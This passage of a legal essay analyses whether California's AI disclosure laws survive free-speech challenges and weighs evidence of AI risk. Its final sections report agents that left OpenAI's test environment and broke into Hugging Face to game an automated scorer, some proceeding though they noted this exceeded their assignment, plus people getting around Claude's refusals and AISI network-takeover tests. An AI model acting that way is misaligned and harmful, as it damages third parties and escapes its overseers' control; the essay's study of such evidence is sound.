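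He resolved the doubt by comparing the two mistakes he might make. *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, in Time, quotes his view that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all," while wrongly ruling against it would seriously infringe First Amendment rights. According to Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, he then reasoned that the right to publish would be moot after an annihilation. This reasoning has the same flaw as the formula in Risk B. If one possible mistake would annihilate everyone, the comparison always favors the government, however unlikely that mistake is.

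Warren also had firmer grounds for his order because the Atomic Energy Act specifically restricts data on nuclear weapons and authorizes injunctions. This distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, which he noted were historical. A state asking a court to stop the release of an AI model would need a similarly specific law. If the release counts as speech, the state would also have to overcome the strong presumption against restraining speech in advance.

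The government's case weakened during the appeal. On the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, a researcher for the defense found reports with detailed information on thermonuclear weapons. The government had put the reports there by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, describing much of the same design. The government dropped the case, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that the magazine ran Morland's article in November. The appeals court never ruled, so Warren's decision has little weight as precedent.

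No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. That does not prove the officials wrong, because they predicted only a higher risk. The injunction, however, could not keep the information secret once others had it. A state that wants to restrict an AI model because of what it reveals would need evidence that people could not easily get the same help from a textbook or a model that anyone can download.

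### Posner's argument and the civil-liberties reply

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, defended a more careful version of Hand's approach. In *Free Speech in an Economic Perspective* (1986), he proposed that the government should restrict speech only if

V + E < P × L / (1 + i)ⁿ

Here V is the value of the speech lost, and E is the cost of legal errors, including the suppression of harmless speech. P is the probability of harm, L is its size, i is a yearly discount rate, and n is the number of years before the harm occurs. Discounting gives imminence some weight, but not much. At a discount rate of three percent, a harm ten years away still counts for about 74 percent of its full size. *Brandenburg* would protect speech that merely advocates a harm ten years away.

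In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner applied the same kind of reasoning to disasters such as asteroid strikes, bioterrorism and runaway technology. He argued that legal and political institutions neglect such risks because people have trouble thinking about tiny probabilities, and politicians gain little by preventing disasters that would probably happen after they leave office. He thought rough numbers were better than none, and gave the example of the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. If human extinction would cost $600 trillion and the yearly chance of it were one in 10 million, the expected cost would be $60 million a year, which a government should count before paying for the accelerator.

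Posner also argued in *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006) that constitutional rights should narrow as danger grows. David Cole, a law professor who later argued for the plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project*, replied in the *New York Review of Books* that a constitution commits a country in advance to principles it will be tempted to abandon in a crisis. In his view, that commitment is worth little if judges reweigh the principles whenever people are afraid.

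Civil libertarians also distrust the numbers that officials would put into the formula. In *Perilous Times* (2004), Geoffrey Stone describes how American governments repeatedly punished dissent in wartime and later came to regret it. Fornieri, in *Dennis v. United States*, credits the two dissenters in that case, Hugo Black and William O. Douglas, with a similar, earlier warning about overreaction and the temptation to trade essential liberty for temporary safety.

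Posner answered in a 2001 *Atlantic* article that officials have more often underestimated dangers, as they did before Pearl Harbor and September 11. Both sides can cite real examples, so history does not show that officials err in only one direction. History gives more reason to distrust officials when the government wants to silence its critics, because they then benefit from exaggerating the threat. They have less to gain from exaggerating the danger of a weapon design or an AI model, though a company might still welcome rules that burden its competitors.

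Posner is right that a legislature should not ignore a danger merely because it is unlikely. Legislators must decide how much to spend on preventing rare disasters, and expected harm is a sensible way to compare them. This method is much less suitable for a judge deciding whether the government may suppress speech, because the judge needs a probability estimate that is open to challenge. Published forecasts of AI catastrophe differ so widely that a state could find one to justify almost any law and a developer could find one to defeat it.

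## What a state must prove to require safety disclosures

A state that only makes developers publish information may not have to prove how likely a catastrophe is. SB 53 makes the largest frontier developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not stop anyone from building or releasing a model. To defend duties like these, a state has to show that outsiders lack the information and that requiring it will do some good. How much proof it needs depends largely on whether a court sees the disclosures as facts about a product or as opinions.

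### Evidence that people lack the information

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four against a California requirement that unlicensed pregnancy centers post a notice that they had no medical license. These centers oppose abortion and often offer counseling and pregnancy tests. The state lost even though the Court assumed that the requirement was subject to Zauderer review, the lenient test for factual commercial disclosures.

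California said it wanted pregnant women to know when they were getting care from licensed professionals. But it had no evidence that women were unaware the centers were unlicensed, and at oral argument its lawyer denied that the law rested on any such confusion. Justice Clarence Thomas called the justification "purely hypothetical." He also found the notice too burdensome, because a billboard that said "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that legislators had heard how delays in finding qualified care harm pregnant women.

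Breyer's evidence showed that a harm existed, but the majority wanted evidence that women lacked the information in the notice. A state defending a safety framework law would be wise to prepare both kinds, because evidence that AI models are dangerous does not show that the public lacks information about how developers manage the danger.

The Central Hudson test also requires a disclosure to advance the state's interest directly and to fit that interest reasonably, though not perfectly. In *Edenfield*, Florida had no studies or even anecdotes about accountants who solicited clients in person. Two years later, in *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Court upheld a rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims. The Bar had filed a 106-page summary of a two-year study. Four dissenters complained that the summary contained almost nothing about sample sizes or methods,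 so the evidence can evidently be quite rough.

A state can defend a disclosure law as a way to inform the public or as a way to prevent disasters, and the two interests need different evidence. Publication obviously informs the public, but the state has to explain why people need the information. In 1996 a federal appeals court blocked Vermont's labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because Vermont claimed only that consumers were curious and not that the milk was unsafe. Nobody will doubt that preventing disasters is important, but a state that relies on that interest has to show that publishing a document changes what companies do.

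### When scientists disagree about a warning

Berkeley, California, required phone retailers to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra while it was on might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allowed. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to let the city enforce the rule. The majority acknowledged that scientists disagreed about the danger but, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, thought the rule did not make retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy."

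Berkeley's notice helped the city's case because it compared a way of carrying a phone with a federal standard and did not say phones were harmful. The majority found each sentence literally true. An earlier version had said the risk was greater for children, but the city dropped that sentence after a trial judge blocked it. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought an ordinary reader would conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe, which the city had not tried to prove. A trial judge later held that federal law overrode the ordinance.

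California had less success with cancer warnings under Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure that covers chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer. The state listed the weedkiller glyphosate because the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had classified it as probably carcinogenic. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and several foreign regulators disagreed. The state eventually offered a warning that described both positions, but in 2023 a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that it still conveyed the disputed claim that glyphosate is unsafe. The warning also failed the Central Hudson test, partly because California could have published its own view instead of making companies do so.

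The agencies were partly answering different questions. The cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while regulators ask whether it does at the doses people encounter. Similarly, an AI model that gives dangerous help in a laboratory test may not give it to the public.

The dispute over acrylamide was about how to apply animal research to people. Acrylamide forms when starchy foods are fried, roasted or baked. It causes tumors in laboratory animals, but dozens of studies have not tied the amounts in food to cancer in people. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order against new lawsuits over missing acrylamide warnings. An ordinary shopper would take "known to cause cancer" to mean that scientists know the chemical causes cancer in humans, but the state may list a chemical based on animal studies alone.

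Sokhansanj and Arnold cite these rulings as evidence that courts no longer limit "controversial" to heated political disputes. That seems right, but the wording of the warnings explains part of the difference in outcomes. Both sides in Berkeley could agree on what the federal guidelines said, while the parties in the other cases disagreed about the warning's central claim. A state that required AI developers to warn that their models could help someone build a biological weapon would probably lose for the same reason. A requirement to publish a model's score on a named test would be much easier to defend.

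AB 56, a California social media law that applies from January 2027, falls somewhere between these examples. It requires platforms to show minors a warning, attributed to the U.S. Surgeon General, that social media "is associated with significant mental health harms." "Associated" is accurate, since much of the research is correlational. But the glyphosate warning failed in court even though it was attributed to a respected agency, and in November 2025 a federal trial judge blocked a comparable Colorado law.

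### Reports that call for opinions

SB 53 avoids the problem with warnings because the developer writes its own account of the risk. This creates a different problem, which the Ninth Circuit addressed in two decisions in 2024.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the state twice a year. Each report had to explain whether and how the company defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and include statistics on the posts it had flagged. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) counts at least 161 separate disclosures in the original law.

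The trial judge had applied Zauderer review and refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed on the parts that X appealed, holding that these reports were not commercial speech and that requiring them would probably fail strict scrutiny. In the opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024), the judges said that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, but its opinions about those policies, and its reasons for them, are "different in character and kind." The judges were not persuaded by the argument that companies had already put their views in writing, because if this were enough, nearly any disclosure about a business's activities would count as commercial.

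A company could comply with AB 587 by saying it did not define hate speech, but the judges thought even that answer would reveal an opinion. They suggested California could instead ask whether a company moderates certain categories of speech, without making it define them. The duty to post terms of service stayed in force because X had not appealed that part. In 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the reporting rules.

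*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks before *X Corp.*, concerned the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Before offering children a new online feature, a business had to write an assessment of how the feature might harm them, for example by exposing them to harmful content, and make a plan to reduce the risk. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argued that this forced its members to give opinions on what is bad for children. The Ninth Circuit agreed. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judges found that the assessments were not commercial speech because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate" the risk.

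California required businesses to write risk assessments that were confidential and that only the attorney general could ask to see. The state argued that this confidentiality should matter, but the judges said it had no legal authority for treating the First Amendment as irrelevant when a business still had to create the report. A state therefore cannot assume that it will avoid a free speech challenge by having developers send their risk assessments to regulators instead of publishing them.

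The Ninth Circuit sent other parts of the Act back to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which blocked the law again in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

### The climate reports

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the case that most resembles a challenge to SB 53. It concerned two California laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on how climate change could affect their finances. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

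The court allowed the state to require reports of emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. It treated the reports as commercial speech, because they contain facts about the company that matter to investors, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges considered each of the state's interests separately. They accepted that the reports would inform investors and help reduce emissions. They rejected a third interest, preventing misleading claims, because the record did not show that companies routinely misled people when they talked about climate change.

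The judges ruled against California on the requirement that companies report emissions from their suppliers and customers. They held that a report about other businesses' conduct is not commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied. Companies would have had to collect the figures from others or rely on industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the record contained no evidence that requiring these reports reduces emissions.

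The court also applied strict scrutiny to SB 261's climate-risk reports, and its reason bears directly on safety frameworks. The law required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their plans. The court saw this as making companies form subjective judgments on a politically contested subject and organize them as the state prescribed.

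California reasonably answered that a company can disclose a risk without endorsing any policy, according to Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). The state also pointed to evidence that institutional investors use such information and that voluntary reports can be selective and inconsistent. The court still thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

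The divided panel's ruling decides only what California can enforce while the case continues. The trial judge must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the rule on suppliers and customers. Both sides can add evidence before a final judgment, but better evidence about investors would not make a prediction factual.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns California's AB 2013, which covers training data. It applies to developers of any size that offer Californians a generative AI system released or substantially changed since January 2022. The developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets and explain how the data serve the system's purpose. It must also give the approximate number of data points and the dates when it collected and first used the data. Other required disclosures include whether the datasets contain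 copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data.

The law contains no legislative findings and exempts some security, aviation and defense systems. It has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it under California's general unfair competition law.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025. Sokhansanj and Arnold place the suit in the Northern District of California, but xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* is addressed to the Central District, where Judge Jesus Bernal heard it. The company made three claims: the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague. Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026.

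The judge rejected xAI's trade secret claim only for the time being. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks the claim could grow stronger because the law reaches back to 2022, when developers did not know they would have to publish anything. But OpenAI and Anthropic have posted fairly general summaries without suing, and if California accepts those, xAI will have trouble showing that compliance reveals valuable secrets. SB 53 is less vulnerable to a trade secret challenge because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

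On vagueness, Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear by itself, but a precise list of topics follows it. xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset," but he noted that the company used the word with ease throughout its complaint.

The speech claim was more difficult. Bernal justified using the Central Hudson test by noting that the Supreme Court had once applied it to advertising that was not inherently misleading. xAI had argued that the summaries might have no value to consumers. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts, Bernal replied that "it strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from them.

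The judge relied on common sense rather than evidence, and he did not expect that reasoning to settle the case. He wrote that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and Vermont's milk-labeling law failed for that reason. He also left the tailoring question open and acknowledged that xAI might later show that the summaries are of little use for important decisions. California should therefore collect evidence of how customers, researchers or business buyers use the summaries companies have posted.

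### A supporter's argument as proof of motive

xAI relied on a phrase about biased data from the California Labor Federation, quoted in the Senate floor analysis, to show that California really wanted to change what AI models say. These analyses normally summarize the arguments of both a bill's supporters and its opponents.

Bernal traced the phrase to the federation and noted that the law does not require developers to report on bias. He also saw an ordinary reason for the disclosures, which is that someone with medical questions may want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. Some people will use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased, but he thought consumers were entitled to do that.

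He was right to discount the federation's phrase. Legislators often vote for a bill while disagreeing with some of its supporters, and in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards despite what a few members of Congress had said about it. If a supporter's argument could prove a law's purpose, an opponent could undermine a law by endorsing it for a bad reason. But xAI could make its argument only because the legislature had not stated the law's purpose.

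California has since made its position slightly harder to defend. According to Popular AI, the state now argues on appeal that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases or limitations might come from. xAI can quote that argument against the state, but the argument does not show a wish to control opinions, because "bias" can mean a statistical flaw as well as a political slant.

### The appeal

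xAI's opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom," reports Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny. It adds that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. In a brief to the Supreme Court in another case, xAI (2026) had argued that duties to speak typically trigger strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach "has no limiting principle."

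California answers in its brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), that facts that help people choose between products are "classic commercial speech." Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the state wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal applied. The article adds that even if the state won under his test, companies would have a stronger basis to sue over other disclosure laws.

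S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a brief that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, joined by 28 scholars and groups, filed in support of California. The brief compares the summaries to ingredient labels, argues for Zauderer review, and points out that xAI has already complied without apparent harm. It also lists interests that the law could serve, including privacy and preventing the sexual exploitation of children, since some training datasets have contained abuse images. Those are serious interests, but a list that supporters wrote in 2026 is weaker evidence of the state's purpose than a legislative finding from 2024 would have been.

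The Knight First Amendment Institute, which often opposes government restrictions on speech, also supports California. It argues in its brief that developers control access to information about their systems and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions (Knight First Amendment Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit judges appeared skeptical of xAI at oral argument, nine days after the climate ruling, and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, which is essentially xAI's point about a limiting principle. AB 2013 remains in effect during the appeal, and Bernal has paused the case in his court.

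California could win the appeal over AB 2013 and still have trouble defending SB 53. The training-data summaries that AB 2013 requires resemble reports of a company's own emissions, because both describe what the company has already done. If the court upholds AB 2013 for that reason, a developer could argue that the safety framework required by SB 53 is different because much of it concerns the future.

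### Whether a safety framework is a compelled opinion

NetChoice's argument against the children's assessments could be made against safety frameworks with few changes. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, as the state defines that term. The definition includes a model evading its developer's control, a danger that some AI researchers consider urgent and others consider fanciful. A company that considers it fanciful must still describe how it assesses the danger, just as AB 587 required a social media company to address hate speech, even if only to say that it had no definition. SB 53 also allows penalties for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

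The state can reply that SB 53 lets developers reach their own conclusions about risk. A developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and may write that it considers a risk remote. This helps the state's case, but SB 261 also let companies reach their own conclusions about climate risk, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny.

A better reply is that a safety framework describes how a company runs its business, including who approves a release, how the company protects its models from theft, and whether outside experts test them. SB 53 requires the developer to follow the framework, so its contents are operating rules rather than opinions on a public controversy. SB 261 required companies to report how outside events might affect them, while SB 53 requires developers to report on the safety of their own products. Federal securities rules also call for predictions,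 since public companies must describe the main risks to their business in annual reports to investors.

That reply is strong for the parts of a framework that describe procedures. It is weaker for the risk assessments, because the children's assessments in *NetChoice* also concerned a company's own products. California could try to distinguish *NetChoice* by arguing that those assessments asked businesses to judge content, but some AI risks also come from content, such as instructions for making a weapon. A court may therefore divide SB 53 by duty, as the Ninth Circuit divided the climate laws:

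| Duty under SB 53 | Closest precedent | What the state would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a new model's release date, intended uses and restrictions | Reports of a company's own emissions | Evidence that users need the facts |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Reports of a company's own emissions | Evidence that officials would otherwise learn too little or too late |
| Describe testing, security and approval procedures | *X Corp.* on existing policies | Evidence that voluntary accounts leave gaps |
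| Explain risk thresholds and summarize risk assessments | SB 261 and *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Proof that would satisfy strict scrutiny, unless the state can distinguish those cases |

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie disclosures to a product. A state could follow that advice by requiring developers to publish the tests they ran, the results, and the safeguards they applied. But the public would not learn from these disclosures whether the developer thinks a model is safe enough to release, or why.

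If strict scrutiny applies, the state must also explain why a rule that burdens less speech would not work. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit suggested regulating emissions directly. The AI equivalent would be a binding safety standard. Most developers would find that far more burdensome than writing a report, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which came close to setting one. To justify requiring disclosures instead, California would need evidence that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard and that officials need developers' own risk assessments to learn how.

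## Tests, trials and incidents as evidence of catastrophic AI risk

Most of the best experimental evidence on AI risk appeared after California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The state could still offer it in court to confirm the danger legislators had in mind, and a legislature writing a new law could cite it. The evidence comes from hacking tests, a biology trial, and incidents in which models being tested broke into real companies' systems. A judge who follows *Brown* would ask whether the model caused the result, how large the effect was, and whether it would also happen outside the test.

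### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. One of its hardest exercises, "The Last Ones," simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

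By May the results had improved further. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower," which the earlier version had never finished. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. A cyberattack that killed many people would probably have to reach such equipment.

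As proof of cause, these tests are much stronger than the video game studies in *Brown*. The testers watched the model carry out the attack, so nobody has to infer from a correlation that it can. One success is enough to show that the attack is possible, but ten attempts are much weaker evidence of how reliably the model can do it. By a standard calculation, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Even the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, because a gap at least that wide could still appear about a quarter of the time if the two versions were equally good.

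The test conditions were easy for the model. AISI told it to attack and gave it access to the network. No defenders were watching, the networks lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone has gained access to them. It can't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Some hospitals and water utilities probably have small, weakly defended systems, but AISI did not test a real hospital or utility.

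The tests also measure the model's capability, not its uplift (how much it adds to what attackers can already do), because AISI did not compare people who had the model with people who lacked it. Criminals already break into poorly defended networks with ordinary tools. A developer could therefore ask what its model adds, much as the Court in *Brown* asked what violent games added to the effects of cartoons. The state's best answer is that the model did about 20 hours of work without a skilled operator.

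AISI has also measured how fast these abilities are growing. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

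Congress relied on similar evidence in *Turner*, where cable's growing share of the market supported a prediction about broadcasters. But AISI's evidence is weaker for the longest tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, AISI has timed few people on them, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. AISI also cautions that its curve is not a forecast. A legislature could reasonably infer from the curve that models will soon be better at hacking, but it would need other evidence to predict how much damage will follow.

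### A biology trial with 153 novices

The fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon began largely with written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But written tests don't measure whether a model's answers help a beginner with laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive in a dish, and until recently nobody had run a large experiment to find out.

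*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. From late June to late August 2025, participants worked without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

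The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three, a difference well within what chance would produce.

Other results favored the LLM group. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The LLM group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished the hardest tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that an LLM makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success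 to more than a doubling.

### How each side would use the result

This was the largest and longest trial of its kind, as a developer challenging a safety law would point out. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, so the novices could get help that a member of the public might not. Even so, the researchers found no significant effect on the outcome they had chosen in advance.

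The participants' surveys would also help the developer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. California's video game law failed in *Brown* partly because it didn't restrict cartoons, and a law that burdens AI developers but not video sites could face the same objection.

The state would answer that the trial was too small to find a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent in the internet group and 40.4 percent in the LLM group, but so few participants in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

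The state's lawyers could also cite *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), a securities case about a cold remedy that some users blamed for their loss of smell. The Supreme Court refused to treat statistical significance as the only reliable sign of causation, though the case concerned what investors would want to know.

The state is right that the trial does not prove LLMs are useless to a novice. That would not be enough under strict scrutiny, because the state bears the risk of uncertainty and the trial was too small to establish an effect. Under *Turner*'s easier standard, the state could combine the results on intermediate steps with other studies to argue that modest uplift is a reasonable inference. It should be careful with the figure of 1.4, because Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the range includes no effect. A challenger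 could easily attack a legislative finding that "AI makes novices 40 percent more successful."

Challengers could also cite the trial's funding, though it seems a weak reason to distrust the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that leading AI developers founded, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the judging was blind.

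Neither side could draw a conclusion about mass casualties from this trial. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project, so someone who passed every task would still have been far from making a weapon. But a group with a year to work and one trained member would have advantages that these students lacked.

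Laboratory success also does not translate directly into danger. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Newer evidence on biology

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The newer evidence concerns the quality of models' advice, and most of it favors the state.

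*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet (95 percent range: 2.63 to 6.87, where 1 would mean no effect). The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that LLMs may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

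A skeptical judge might compare accuracy on computer-based tasks with the word-completion test in *Brown*, which showed a clear effect but did not connect it to violence. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because planning an experiment is part of making a pathogen, whereas completing "explo_e" is no part of hurting anyone. But planning is only one part, and the laboratory trial suggests that it may not be the one that stops most beginners.

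The most useful work for the state may be *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which describes how researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the models. The mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, including on which materials to use, while 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice held the participants back, a repeat of the trial with current models could turn out differently.

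This is a plausible explanation of the null result, and it matches what Hong and colleagues saw when models got genetic sequences wrong. But it is a prediction about an experiment nobody has run. Even with better advice, novices might get stuck at the next obstacle, for example by not noticing that their cells are dying.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) doubt that inexperience is much of an obstacle. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work at SecureBio to argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But nearly everyone in both groups failed to complete the central tasks, which counts against the paper's argument.

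Actual attempts at misuse are harder to interpret. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article that draws on the Guardian, recounts five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, and some found ways around its refusals. In India, police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others asked chatbots about a poison. These cases show that people with suspicious aims try to use AI models, whereas California had no comparable evidence about any particular child in *Brown*. But legitimate laboratories run similar experiments, and it's unclear whether the AI answers helped anyone.

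### The breach at Hugging Face

The evidence about loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside the limits its developer set, changed considerably in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. It ran both models as agents, meaning copies that can use a computer and take many steps without a person's approval. Some agents left the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

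According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server workers that handle datasets for Hugging Face, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. They also misused a customer's account at one other company and a customer's application at another, though OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised those companies' own platforms.

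Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace its credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose model was responsible. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to relate to OpenAI's test.

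That is a serious computer crime, but a very small event by the standard of a catastrophic risk law. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No injuries appear in the published accounts. Nobody has published a total cost, but a few days of intrusion and some weeks of repairs at one company would not normally cost close to $1 billion.

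### What the investigators could establish

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

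Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some noted in their reasoning that the break-in was outside their assignment but went ahead anyway.

Hugging Face's own analysis also describes the agents' aims in fairly mild terms. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious (Fortune, 2026). A developer would stress this in court. The state could reply that a model can cause harm without a harmful goal, and the breach is good evidence for that.

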